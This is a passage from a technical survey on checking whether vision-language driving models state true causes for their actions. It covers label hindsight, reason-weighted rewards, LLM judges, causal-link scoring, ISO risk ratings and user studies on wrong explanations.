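The proposed remedy keeps the recorded path but gives it to the model later. The model first reasons from the scene alone and commits to a decision, such as slowing to a stop. It then gets six possible paths, one of them a close match to the recorded one, and chooses the path that best fits its decision. The recorded path therefore serves as a check on the decision, and the model cannot use it as a clue.

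Even without training, this order raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 28.1% to 56.6%, where guessing would give 16.7%. Seeing the options first apparently led the model to compare paths with one another instead of working out what the scene required.

The order also mattered when the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B to imitate the teacher. A student trained on texts in which the teacher saw the six paths from the start chose correctly 64.0% of the time, and its reasons scored 0.620 out of 1. A student trained on texts in which the teacher decided first chose correctly 82.4% of the time, and its reasons scored 0.909. The teacher did the scoring, which probably favours both students, so the difference between them is more informative than either score. Some of that difference may come from the answer format, since one student learned to answer in one step and the other in two.

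### Rewards for the path alone

In reinforcement learning, a model that chooses the right path for a false reason gets the full reward if the reward depends only on the path. To correct this, the researchers multiplied the path reward by a score for the reason:

$$R = R_{\text{path}} \times \frac{\sum_k w_k b_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

$R_{\text{path}}$ is 1 for the right path and 0 otherwise. Each $b_k$ is 1 if the reason meets criterion $k$ for that scene, such as mentioning a particular stopped car, and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. A good reason for the wrong path gets no reward. The table shows the share of right paths and the score out of 1 for reasons under each kind of reward.

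| Reward | Qwen3-VL-8B: right path | Qwen3-VL-8B: reasons | Qwen3.5-4B: right path | Qwen3.5-4B: reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 56.6% | 0.431 | 65.6% | 0.738 |
| Path only | 76.4% | 0.442 | 79.0% | 0.805 |
| Path and reason | 77.9% | 0.658 | 82.2% | 0.822 |

With the path-only reward, Qwen3-VL-8B got much better at choosing paths, but its reasons hardly improved. Qwen3.5-4B's reasons, however, improved about four fifths as much with the path-only reward as with the fuller reward. Rewarding only paths can therefore improve reasons too. Similarly, Foutter and colleagues found that a reward for path accuracy also made Alpamayo's outputs pass more consistency checks. Much may depend on how good a model's reasons are to begin with, but two models are too few to tell.

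The fuller reward relies on criteria that a VLM writes from the images before training starts. A judge then applies them to the text without seeing the scene, so if a criterion names the wrong car, the judge will reward a false cause. The models that wrote the criteria, judged the reasons and produced the final scores all belong to the Qwen family, so they may make the same mistakes. However, the paper reports strong agreement between the final scores and human ratings. The score for the reasons also rose from 0.522 to 0.636 on 500 scenes from nuScenes, which was not part of the training data.

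### Chain of Causation labels

NVIDIA's labels for Alpamayo, which it calls the Chain of Causation, deal with hindsight in another way. The labeller does see the future, but may use only earlier evidence as a cause. As *Alpamayo-R1* describes it, human labelling works as follows:

1. Staff choose a clip that contains a clear decision and mark a moment, usually half a second before the vehicle starts to change its behaviour.
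2. An annotator watches the two seconds before that moment and lists whatever might affect the decision, such as a red light, a pedestrian or a narrowing lane.
3. The annotator watches the next six seconds and picks the first decision from a fixed list, with at most one entry for speed ("yield") and one for steering ("lane change").
4. The annotator writes a reason that uses only the listed evidence, plus the route or traffic rules where they apply.

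Fixing the list of evidence first should prevent an annotator from inventing a sign to explain a turn. It does not remove hindsight completely, because the annotator already knows the outcome when choosing which item on the list explains it.

A second annotator checks every label, and auditors review a further 10–20%. They reject circular reasons, misattributed causes and missing conditions. They also prefer the immediate cause, so if the vehicle is waiting behind a stopped car at a red light, the label should name the car. This makes the labels more consistent, but a model trained on them will tend to leave out the light, which is also a true cause.

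People label only about a tenth of the data, and GPT-5 labels most of the 700,000 video segments. GPT-5's input includes the future video and path, and it is instructed to take its evidence from the first two seconds. The labelling tool for people separates the past from the future, but GPT-5 has to keep them separate by following the prompt. The hindsight experiment gives some reason to doubt that it always does, since the teacher in that experiment was also instructed to reason from the scene.

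To evaluate the labels, NVIDIA had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples. The questions covered the decision, whether the causal factors were present, and whether the link between cause and effect was valid. This evaluation can detect a wrong cause because it tests the link directly, and GPT-5's verdicts agreed with people's 92% of the time. The structured labels scored 132.8% higher on causal links than free-form reasons. If the score is a percentage of correct answers, the free-form reasons must have scored below 43%, so they were a weak baseline. GPT-5 had also written labels of this kind itself, so it may have overlooked the mistakes it tends to make.

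The effect on driving is easier to measure. NVIDIA trained three versions of a small model, each of which predicted six possible paths per clip. The table gives the average error, in metres, of the best of the six paths over six seconds.

| What the model learned to output | Ordinary clips | Difficult clips |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.834 | 0.994 |
| Simple manoeuvres, then path | 0.821 | 0.928 |
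| Chain of Causation, then path | 0.794 | 0.868 |

On difficult clips, naming simple manoeuvres such as "steer left" alone gave about half of the total improvement. The other half came with the full reasons, but these also describe more of the scene, so the gain does not prove that true causes helped. Training another version on equally detailed reasons with the causes mixed up would test that. In simulation, Alpamayo left the road 35% less often than a path-only model and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users. NVIDIA ran 75 scenarios, so these percentages may reflect only a few incidents.

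Reinforcement learning then raised the quality of the reasons by 45%, as scored by a large reasoning model that compared them with the reference labels. This scoring model can penalise a wrong cause if the reference is right. But it receives only the last frame before the decision, so it has little basis for correcting a reference that has the order of events wrong.

### Remedies that supply structure

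More training on driving does not in itself correct wrong causes. Several driving models answered questions about causes worse than related general models in CausalDriveBench, and Oh and Lee's counterfactual training made models stop more often without improving their judgment of when to stop. Other researchers have therefore tried to give models the structure of a scene explicitly.

Schmalfuss and colleagues supply human-made causal graphs in CASCADE, and Bao and colleagues link each reason to regions of the image. Cheng and colleagues design a network around a graph of driving states. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Scene Narration*, leave the model unchanged and rewrite its input text.

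| Remedy | Measured gain | Could the measure detect a wrong cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs (Schmalfuss and colleagues) | None yet, as they trained and scored no model | Yes, by comparing arrows |
| Reasons linked to image regions (Bao and colleagues) | Score for reasons up by 0.31 out of 1 | Yes, for the main cause |
| Graph of driving states (Cheng and colleagues) | BLEU-4 from 8.2 to 9.1, CIDEr from 75.5 to 94.1, METEOR from 14.6 to 14.0 | Not reliably |
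| Rewritten input (Li and colleagues) | Driving score up by 31.1% and 24.5% on two versions of a model | No |

CASCADE's graphs contain the ego vehicle, other road users, traffic lights, objects and parts of the road, with start and end times for what each one does. Annotators had to give a cause for every stop, slowing or yielding, even if it was only "unknown", and they recorded 3,749 direct causal links. A program can compare a model's causal links with these one by one, so a link that swaps cause and effect counts as an error even when both events are in the clip.

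Making the graphs takes too long for them to replace automatic labels. Annotating and reviewing 2,066 clips took about 1,500 hours, and at that rate 700,000 clips would take about half a million hours. The graphs are more useful as a reference for checking a model's written reasons, which is one of the purposes Schmalfuss and colleagues intend. But they leave out interactions that don't involve the ego vehicle, so they would not help to check an explanation of a crash between two other cars.

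The AnchorReasoning dataset covers 416,119 frames of unusual driving situations. People choose up to five things per frame that affect the driving decision, rank them and mark where they are. Language models then describe how each one affects the vehicle and combine the effects into a reason. A model trained on the dataset learns to find the important things before reasoning about them.

GPT-5.5 marks each reason against the reference, with one mark for naming the main factor and one for the direction of its effect, so an answer that names the wrong object loses a mark. But the published score averages the two, so a score of 0.5 could mean that every cause was wrong and every effect right. Some of the gain comes from learning what kind of answer earns marks, as when the smallest model's score rose from 0.05 to 0.71.

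The two Alpamayo models make a fairer comparison, since both started at about 0.6. Alpamayo 1.5 rose to 0.80, while Alpamayo-R1 stayed at 0.61. After training, Alpamayo 1.5 placed 92% of its matched points on the right object and Alpamayo-R1 only 40%. This fits the idea that locating the evidence improves the reason, but the comparison covers only one pair of models. When Bao and colleagues tested the links to image regions separately, they measured only the effect on paths. Without the links, Alpamayo 1.5's average error over five seconds was 3.26 metres instead of 2.94.

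Cheng and colleagues base MCAM on a sensible counterfactual idea of cause. A vehicle is in a safe state, something in its surroundings changes, and danger would follow if the driver did nothing. The cause of the driver's action is whatever made it necessary. However, the network implements this idea as a learned weighting of features from the start, the end and the whole of the clip. Training does not force those features to match the states in the graph, and the network does not output a graph that anyone could check.

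With the same feature extractor, the causal module raised CIDEr from 79.8 to 92.9, but CIDEr cannot show whether the module made the stated causes more accurate. In one of the researchers' examples, the model attributed a stop to the car in front, although they thought the red light was the more likely cause.

Causal Scene Narration, by Li and colleagues, changes the text given to the driving model LMDrive. LMDrive normally receives separate messages such as "Turn left" and "Pedestrians ahead". The method uses rules to join them into one instruction to turn left but yield to a pedestrian 12 metres away. The rules use "but" for something blocking the vehicle's path, "yield before" for something crossing it and "because" for relevant background.

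The new text also contains more facts, such as distances and speeds. To separate the two effects, the researchers tested the same facts without the connecting words. On the original model, the connecting words accounted for an estimated 39% of the gain, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 71%. On a version with further training, they accounted for an estimated 13.5%, and the interval included zero. The original model did better on five of the 16 simulated routes, worse on seven and about the same on four, so its average rose only because large gains on a few routes outweighed the losses.

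The study measures how well the model drives but not whether it can explain its decisions. The rules could even introduce false causes, since their examples of background to be introduced with "because" include a vehicle in a neighbouring lane that does not conflict with the manoeuvre. If that vehicle has no effect on the decision, the model is given a false reason before it produces any text.

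## Detecting wrong causal links automatically

None of these training methods guarantees that a model's stated causes are true, so someone still has to check its explanations. A program can do part of this work by breaking an explanation into cause-and-effect links and testing each one. The best language models are very good at telling whether two texts give the same account of an incident, but there is much less evidence that any automatic method can tell whether a stated cause is true of the scene.

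### A checking procedure

Suppose a model outputs, "It was raining, so the road was wet, and the car slowed because a white van braked." A checker would work through it as follows:

1. Split the explanation into claims that can be true or false separately: it was raining, the road was wet, a white van braked, the car slowed.
2. Extract the causal links: rain → wet road, and van brakes → car slows.
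3. Check that each thing named is in the video.
4. Check each link between things that are there.
5. Record the type of error, such as an invented object, a reversed link or a missing step.

Checking whether the things mentioned in an explanation were really there, before checking the causal links between them, separates hallucinations from causal errors. If there was no van, the second link is false, but the error is a hallucination because the model invented the vehicle.

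A language model usually does the extraction. *DMC-CF* (2026), a benchmark of counterfactual questions about video, prompts a model to turn a written account of the causes in a clip into a numbered list in which each entry lists the entries it depends on. In the prompt's example, a block sliding across a rough board slows because of both its initial motion and friction, and it stops because it has slowed and the board is long enough. This format can also show that a skid needed both hard braking and ice, which a plain list of cause-and-effect pairs cannot.

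Extracting causal links from an explanation introduces errors. *Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision* (2025) describes a system that draws causal graphs from videos of everyday activities. People judged 88% of its links valid. If extraction from a traffic explanation were equally accurate and its errors were independent, a three-link chain would be entirely correct only about 69% of the time. The system's errors often came from treating one event as the cause of the next just because it came first, which is also a mistake the checker is supposed to catch.

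The third step could follow the method that Long, Guo and colleagues (2025) used in *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*. They split each description of a street scene into sentences and gave GPT-4o the image together with the dataset's record of the objects, weather and time of day. GPT-4o then checked whether the objects in each sentence existed and had the right properties and positions, and people verified the results. A vehicle on the road has no such record and would have to rely on its own object detector.

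### Scoring things and links

Let $L$ be the set of directed links in the answer and $L^*$ the set in the reference. Precision is the share of the answer's links that are in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's links that are in the answer, and F1 combines the two:

$$P = \frac{|L \cap L^*|}{|L|}, \qquad R = \frac{|L \cap L^*|}{|L^*|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The same formulas work for the things named, including events and conditions. Counting three kinds of wrong arrow also helps. An arrow is missing if only the reference links two things, extra if only the answer links them, and reversed if both link them in opposite directions.

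Suppose the reference is

rain → wet road → longer braking distance → car slows

and the answer is

car slows → rain → wet road → longer braking distance

All four things match, so F1 for things is 1. The answer and the reference each have three links and share two, so precision, recall and F1 for links are all 0.67. The answer lacks the link from braking distance to slowing and has an extra one from slowing to rain. Unlike BLEU, this score depends on the direction of each link, but 0.67 is still high for an explanation that says a car's slowing causes rain.

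| Answer | F1, things | F1, links | Missing | Extra | Reversed | F1, with indirect links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car slows → rain → wet road → longer braking distance | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| car slows → longer braking distance → wet road → rain | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| rain → car slows | 0.67 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.29 |

The last answer is true but skips two steps, so it scores 0 for links, while the false answer in the first row scores 0.67. One remedy is to add an arrow from each event to everything further down its chain before comparing. The reference then has six arrows, including one from rain to slowing, and the short answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/6. The error in the first row also becomes clearer, because that answer now has three reversed arrows, which make slowing a cause of the rain, the wet road and the longer braking distance.

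Even with this change, the first answer scores higher than the true one, because F1 penalises omissions and weights every link equally. Reporting precision and the three counts alongside F1 is therefore safer. An extra link also needs checking before it is counted as false, because the reference may omit a true cause.

### How reliable LLM judges are

An LLM judge can compare an explanation with a reference text without a causal graph. DashBench includes explicit causal criteria in its judge's prompt. The judge may accept small differences in phrasing or in the type of object, but it must answer "no" if the explanation misrepresents who caused the danger.

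To choose a judge, Manalu and colleagues took 100 responses from each of five models. Three people decided whether each response matched the reference, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers then measured each candidate judge's agreement with these decisions using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of responses on which the judge and people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers "yes". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.96 over the five models, Llama 3.1 averaged 0.85, and an ensemble of three models averaged 0.54.

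The correction for chance matters because most answers in DashBench are wrong. The 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 passes only about 9% of the time, so a judge that marked every response wrong would agree with people on about 91 of the model's 100 responses and still have a kappa of 0. The correction also makes kappa sensitive to single disagreements. If the sample resembled the full benchmark, one disagreement over an InternVL3.5 response would lower kappa by about 0.06. The differences between DeepSeek-V3's scores for the five models, which range from 0.93 to 1.00, may therefore reflect only one or two responses each. The gap between 0.96 and 0.54 is much too large to be explained by so few responses.

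The ensemble's poor result is weak evidence against combining judges. The ensemble consisted of three older models, Command-R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and accepted an answer if any of them did. If each model independently accepted 10% of bad answers, this rule would accept about 27% of them, while a majority vote would accept about 3%.

DeepSeek-V3's high kappa shows only that its text comparisons agree with people's. The three people compared the same two texts as DeepSeek-V3 and did not watch the video at this stage. If a reference names the wrong cause, they and DeepSeek-V3 will both accept an answer that repeats it. Agreement on a single yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show that they found the same fault.

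Repeating the judging gave stable results, with standard deviations of at most 0.7 percentage points over five runs. Yet InternVL3.5 averaged 10.84% in these runs and 8.64% in the main results, a gap about nine times its standard deviation. Something other than random variation must explain the gap, perhaps a different version of the judge or a different set of responses. The gap is small compared with GPT-5's lead but large enough to change the ranking of some weaker models.

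### Judges that agree with each other

When there are no human ratings, researchers sometimes compare two judges instead. In CausalDriveBench, the reasoning scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o correlated at $r = 0.97$. Chembu and colleagues calculated this from each judge's average scores for 13 models, so the judges could have disagreed on many individual answers. Orion's unusually low score also raises the correlation.

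The judges could agree perfectly and still be wrong. If both tended to count irrelevant things as causes, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it drafted the benchmark's graphs, they would accept the same false explanations.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of court cases, three LLM judges agreed much more closely on how comprehensive an answer was than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09 on the same coefficient). But each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. The study concludes that the judges follow a shared pattern of their own. That is plausible, but people who agree so little provide a noisy standard, so even an excellent judge would not correlate strongly with it.

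How well an LLM judge detects bad explanations also depends on the question it is asked. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested three LLM judges on explanations of why a system had denied a request. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84–89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely distinguished explanations that would have helped the person from those that would not. Their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen helpful explanation gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen unhelpful one, was 0.56–0.62, where guessing gives 0.5. When asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved, one judge reached 0.96.

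Part of this difference is legitimate, because these requests had been denied for several reasons at once. A stated reason could be true even though fixing it alone would change nothing, just as a car facing both a red light and a stationary vehicle would still have to stop if the light were green. Still, the result suggests asking a judge "Would the car have kept its speed if the van had not braked?" rather than "Is this reason correct?" The judges in that study had the full facts of each case in writing. A judge of traffic explanations would need an equally reliable account of the scene, which is usually missing.

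There is little direct evidence on how well LLM judges apply causal criteria. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) reports that an LLM judge matched people's labels 74–88% of the time on causal and practical criteria for explanations of software failures, but only about 58% of the time on brevity. It used only 24 explanations, so an observed rate of 75% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 55% to 88%. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found kappas of 0.2–0.4, conventionally called "fair", but its confidence intervals showed that its sample of 30 documents was also too small for reliable estimates.

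*An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (2026) compares the language model GLM-4.7's scores for counterfactual answers with those of three researchers who did not know the model's scores. It concludes that GLM-4.7 reliably approximates expert judgement. But the researchers gave each answer a single score out of 10 that covered causal consistency, physical plausibility, safety awareness, grounding in the scene and hallucination, so GLM-4.7's score could match theirs even when its assessment of the cause differed.

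### Annotated graphs and rules

The most direct way to test a link is to compare it with an annotated graph, if someone has drawn one for the clip. The checker first has to match the explanation's words to the graph's entries, for example "the white van" to one of several vehicles. If it picks the wrong vehicle, it counts one missing link and one extra link even though the explanation is correct.

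A graph can also show what kind of effect a cause had. Chembu and colleagues label each arrow to the ego vehicle as letting it proceed, stopping it from proceeding, or limiting its speed or sideways position. "The car stopped because the light was green" links the right two things but gives the light the opposite effect. Precision and recall would miss this error unless the labels also had to match.

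Rules can detect wrong causal links without a graph or a reference. *teLLMe Why (Ain't Nothing but a Jam)* (Li and Ortiz, 2026) analyses dashcam data with a list of forbidden links, such as one from traffic density to weather. A similar rule that a vehicle's motion cannot cause weather would reject "car slows → rain" in the worked example and keep the two correct links. Another rule could reject any link whose cause starts after its effect, provided the extraction step treats a pedestrian's approach and crossing as separate events.

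Such rules take little compute and anyone can inspect them, but they catch only impossible causes. No general rule could have rejected the red-light explanation of DashBench's car-door accident, because running a red light often causes crashes. Rules can also reject a true statement if the extraction is inaccurate, for example if it treats rain on the windscreen as a change in the weather.

### Estimates from traffic data

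Another source of evidence is how traffic usually behaves. The teLLMe system cuts dashcam recordings into fixed-length windows and records the weather, road type, time of day and number of vehicles in each. It then builds a causal graph with the PC algorithm, which starts with a line between every pair of variables and removes those that statistical tests show are unnecessary. Logical rules and the list of forbidden links help to decide the directions of the remaining lines, turning them into arrows. Li and Ortiz repeat this on 20 random resamples of the data and report how often each arrow appears, so that users can distrust the unstable ones.

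A user can then ask, for example, how rain affects traffic density at urban junctions in peak hours. A language model turns the question into a treatment, an outcome and a set of conditions, and the program rejects any variable that is not in the data. It estimates the effect with the regression

$$Y = \alpha + \beta T + \gamma^{\top} Z + \varepsilon$$

where $Y$ is traffic density, $T$ is 1 for rain and 0 for clear weather, $Z$ contains the variables it adjusts for, and $\beta$ is the estimated effect.

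| Comparison | Estimated effect on density | 95% interval | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain instead of clear weather, urban junctions, peak hours | −0.036 | −0.047 to −0.024 | 1,840 and 7,681 |
| Peak instead of off-peak hours, highways, clear weather | 0.024 | 0.014 to 0.034 | 4,268 and 6,154 |

The intervals exclude zero, but they are probably too narrow, because the method treats all windows as independent. The adjustment is also doubtful, because $Z$ includes the total number of objects in the window in both cases. That total presumably counts the vehicles whose density is the outcome, so adjusting for it could remove much of a real effect. Rain may also make vehicles harder to detect, which would lower measured density even if traffic stayed the same. The learned graph has no direct arrow from treatment to outcome in either case, so a checker would get different answers from the graph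 and the regression.

Li and Ortiz present teLLMe as a tool for generating hypotheses and note that the data lack driver intent, road surface and weather severity. The larger problem for checking explanations is that these estimates describe traffic in general, not the driver in one clip. The estimates could at most suggest which explanations to check more closely because the stated cause rarely has the stated effect.

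### Recording the type of error in Drive-P2D

*AutoDriDM* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates the last step of the procedure. The benchmark, also called Drive-P2D, has 6,650 multiple-choice questions about 1,295 front-camera images. The paper sorts the faults in models' written reasoning into nine types.

| Error type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning error | The reasoning is invalid or contradicts causality or traffic rules, even if perception is right |
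| Semantic feature omission | The model overlooks or misjudges a cue, such as a brake light |
| Hallucination | It invents an object, property or relation |
| Modality imbalance | It relies too much on the text or on the image |
| Spatial relation misjudgement | It gets a distance or relative position wrong |
| Limited logical inference | It decides from too small a part of the scene |
| Generalisation deficit | It fails in rare situations, such as roadworks |
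| Decision boundary instability | A small change in the input greatly changes its action |
| Target priority misjudgement | It ranks goals wrongly, such as keeping speed over yielding |

False causes have no error type of their own. "The car slowed, so it rained" is a logical error because it contradicts causality, but it could also count as a hallucination because it invents a relation. Some error types cannot be identified from a single answer. Detecting instability, for example, requires changing the input and running the model again.

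To apply these labels on a large scale, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model on 1,500 human-labelled pieces of reasoning. On a test set of 480, its labels matched the human ones exactly in 64.79% of cases, partly in 13.33% and not at all in 21.88%. It did about equally well on dangerous scenes and others. In an earlier, smaller test, it matched the human labels exactly in 65.36% of cases, while GPT-4.1 and the same Qwen model without fine-tuning each did so in 48.09%. Tang and colleagues say that test covered 180 outputs, but the published percentages for partial matches fit a total of 139.

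The fine-tuning clearly helped, but the tagger is still at least partly wrong in over a third of cases, so it is better suited to comparing large groups of answers than to judging a single explanation. The overall figures also do not show how accurate it is on logical errors.

Those errors were the most common type in the reasoning of both Qwen models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, ahead of omissions and hallucinations. Another benchmark, *AutoDrive-QA* (2025), attributes 48.86% of errors on planning questions to logical inconsistencies. It determines the type of error from the wrong option the model chose, and there are only three types, so a model choosing evenly among them would reach 33%. Its example of a logical inconsistency is advice to keep driving instead of yielding to an emergency vehicle, which is a bad decision, not a false cause. Neither benchmark therefore measures how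 often models state false causes.

### Checks without a reference

A vehicle on the road has no reference text, annotated graph or correct answer. This rules out link recall, since nobody can count missing causes without a list of the true ones. It also rules out DashBench's judge, Lingo-Judge and the Drive-P2D tagger, whose input includes the correct answer.

| Check | Works without a reference? | Can it reject "The rain started because the car slowed"? | Can it reject a possible but false cause? |
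|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge comparing texts | No | Yes | Yes, if the reference is right |
| Annotated graph | No | Only if the graph includes weather | Yes |
| Rules | Yes | Yes | No |
| Estimates from traffic data | Yes | Yes, with forbidden links | No, only flag it as unusual |
| Agreement among models | Yes | Probably | Only if the models do not share the error |

The vehicle can check the objects named in an explanation against its object detector's output, and the explanation itself against its planned path. A mismatch is a good reason not to trust the explanation, but a false cause can pass both checks. For example, "Slowing for the parked lorry" passes if the detector finds a parked lorry and the planned path has the vehicle slowing down, even if the vehicle is slowing for a bend.

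Agreement among models offers a way to check the content itself. Long and colleagues generated several descriptions of the same street scene with three small VLMs, turned each description into a vector and stacked the vectors as the rows of a matrix $M$. They then computed a simpler matrix $R$ that keeps at least 95% of the variation in $M$ and so mainly preserves what the descriptions have in common. The suspicion score of description $i$ is its distance from that common pattern,

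$$h_i = \lVert M_i - R_i \rVert$$

and the method selects the description with the lowest score.

On 300 nuScenes images, 87% of the selected descriptions were free of hallucinations, compared with 71–80% for single models. When the models debated and revised their descriptions instead, the figure was only 79–82%. Choosing among several descriptions from the same model helped by just one to seven points, so most of the benefit came from combining different models. The method took 0.84 seconds per scene, which is fast enough for explaining a manoeuvre to a passenger but slow for deciding whether to brake, since a car at 50 km/h travels about 12 metres in that time.

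Long and colleagues checked objects, properties and positions, and their method would probably work less well for causes. An explanation that reverses cause and effect uses the same words as the correct one and tends to have a similar vector, so it could stay close to the common pattern. The method may also favour vague answers. In a published example, the description with the lowest score mentioned parked cars and a pedestrian but no colours, which left little to get wrong. An explanation such as "The car slowed because of traffic conditions" would have the same advantage.

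The more serious limitation, which Long and colleagues acknowledge, is that agreement cannot correct an error that all the models make. Suppose three models each give a false cause in 20 of 100 clips. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in fewer than one clip, so at most about 1.5% of their unanimous answers will be false. But suppose 15 of those 20 errors occur in the same clips for every model, because all three have learned to give rain as the cause whenever a road is wet. About 17% of their unanimous answers will then be false, even though each model is as accurate as before. Models that learn from similar text are likely to share such errors, so disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the stated cause is true.

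## Weighting errors by the danger they create

Link F1 weights every link equally, so it drops by the same amount whether an explanation leaves out why the road was wet or why the car had to slow. An explanation with a trivial gap can therefore get the same score as one that would mislead somebody about a hazard.

Take the earlier chain from rain to the car slowing, and give its three links the weights 1, 2 and 3. The weights are illustrative. They express the idea that links closer to the car's action matter more, and nobody has measured them. With $L$ and $L^*$ again standing for the links in the answer and the reference, and $w_e$ for the weight of link $e$, weighted recall is

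$$R_w = \frac{\sum_{e \in L \cap L^*} w_e}{\sum_{e \in L^*} w_e}$$

| Link the answer omits | Ordinary recall | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|
| rain → wet road | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| wet road → longer braking distance | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| longer braking distance → car slows | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Weighted recall still ignores false links that the answer adds. Suppose an explanation gives all three links correctly, then adds that the crossing is clear because a pedestrian has gone back to the kerb, when she is still in the road. Its weighted recall is 1. The false link isn't in the reference and so has no weight, and someone has to assign one based on what the false statement could lead to.

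### Severity, exposure and controllability

Car makers already have a method for rating vehicle faults by the danger they create. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often a vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm.

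A table in the standard turns the three ratings into a level from A to D, which determines how rigorous the development work must be. If all three ratings are at least 1, their sum gives the same level as the table: 7 means A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management. Level D therefore applies only to hazards that could kill, that many drivers could not control and that arise in common situations.

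ISO 21448 is a closer match for false causes than ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions such as a failed sensor, because a VLM that outputs a false cause may have no broken part. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, such as a camera that cannot pick out a pedestrian against low sun. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which might include a driver who stops watching the road because the car's commentary has been convincing so far.

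The three ratings carry over to explanations reasonably well. One can ask how bad the result of believing a false cause would be, how often the situation arises in which it matters, and whether anyone could notice the mistake in time. The levels from A to D do not carry over, because they apply to hazardous events involving a vehicle. "Slowing for the parked lorry" cannot injure anyone until a person or a program acts on it. The expected harm from a type of error therefore needs an extra factor:

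$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{error}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{acted on}) \times \text{size of harm}$$

The first factor is also missing from the ISO 26262 ratings, because exposure there refers to the driving situation, not to how often the fault occurs.

### One false cause, four uses

Suppose a vehicle slows in the rain for a cyclist coming out from behind a van, and the model's explanation is "Slowing because of the rain". The harm this error could do depends on who uses the explanation.

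A passenger in a fully automated car has no controls to misuse, and the car has already slowed, so the main risk is misplaced trust or unease. The same sentence is more dangerous for a driver who has to supervise the car, because it gives the driver no reason to look for a cyclist.

If the car then hits the cyclist, the sentence may end up in a crash report, giving the weather as the cause and omitting the cyclist. An insurer who reads the report without watching the video can't easily notice the error. *Believing without Seeing* (2025), a study of how to judge VLM explanations when the user cannot see the image, warns that such users are especially likely to rely too much on the explanations.

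One false training label does little damage, but if 1% of the 700,000 video segments that NVIDIA labelled for Alpamayo had a false cause, 7,000 labels would be wrong. Those errors might largely cancel out if they were unrelated to each other. But if most of them gave rain as the reason for slowing near cyclists, a model trained on the labels could learn to pay too little attention to cyclists.

A wrong explanation is most directly dangerous when it feeds a planner, because one that mentions only rain gives the planner no information about a cyclist who needs room. Models differ in how much the text affects the car's path. Where it has no effect, a false cause cannot misdirect the car, but the explanation can still mislead engineers who read it, even when the cause it gives is true. Suryana and colleagues warn that such explanations, which may be rationalisations after the fact, can create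 false confidence in safety-critical systems.

### How wrong explanations affect people

Whether passengers act on a false cause depends partly on whether they notice it. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people simulated videos of an automated car driving correctly. Each person saw nine scenes, each in three versions with the same driving but different explanations. In a scene where the car brakes for a pedestrian, the accurate version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version wrongly gave a cyclist as the reason, and the third also gave the wrong action, "Merging right". For each video, participants gave ratings from 0 to 10 and chose whether to rely on the car or take control themselves.

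| Measure | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car (%) | 36.5 | 24.3 | 16.0 |

A wrong reason lowered participants' confidence in the driving by about 1.5 points, although the driving had not changed. The effect may be smaller on a real journey. Participants saw the same scene with and without the error, which made the error easy to spot, and their average age was under 24. The published example of a wrong reason also names a cyclist who is not there, so in that case people were reacting to a hallucination, not a causal error.

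The study also shows why passengers' reactions are a poor guide to danger. Kaufman and colleagues divided the wrong actions by whether an accident would have followed if the car had done what it announced. The dangerous ones lowered confidence by a further 0.45 points and satisfaction by 0.46, but had no significant effect on whether people would rely on the car. For wrong reasons, the drop in comfort and confidence was smaller in scenes that people considered more harmful, possibly because both were already lower there. Weighting errors by these ratings would make a wrong reason count for less in a riskier scene.

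In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) tested longer exposure to errors by putting 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator for three rides of four to six minutes. On one ride, one of 22 explanations was wrong, for example calling a car a van. On another, 12 of 24 were wrong, including "moving because traffic light is switched off" when the light was green. The car drove safely throughout. With the higher error rate, perceived safety fell from 4.93 to 3.86 on a seven-point scale and anxiety rose from 2.79 to 3.93. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but felt obliged to check that the car was making the right decisions.

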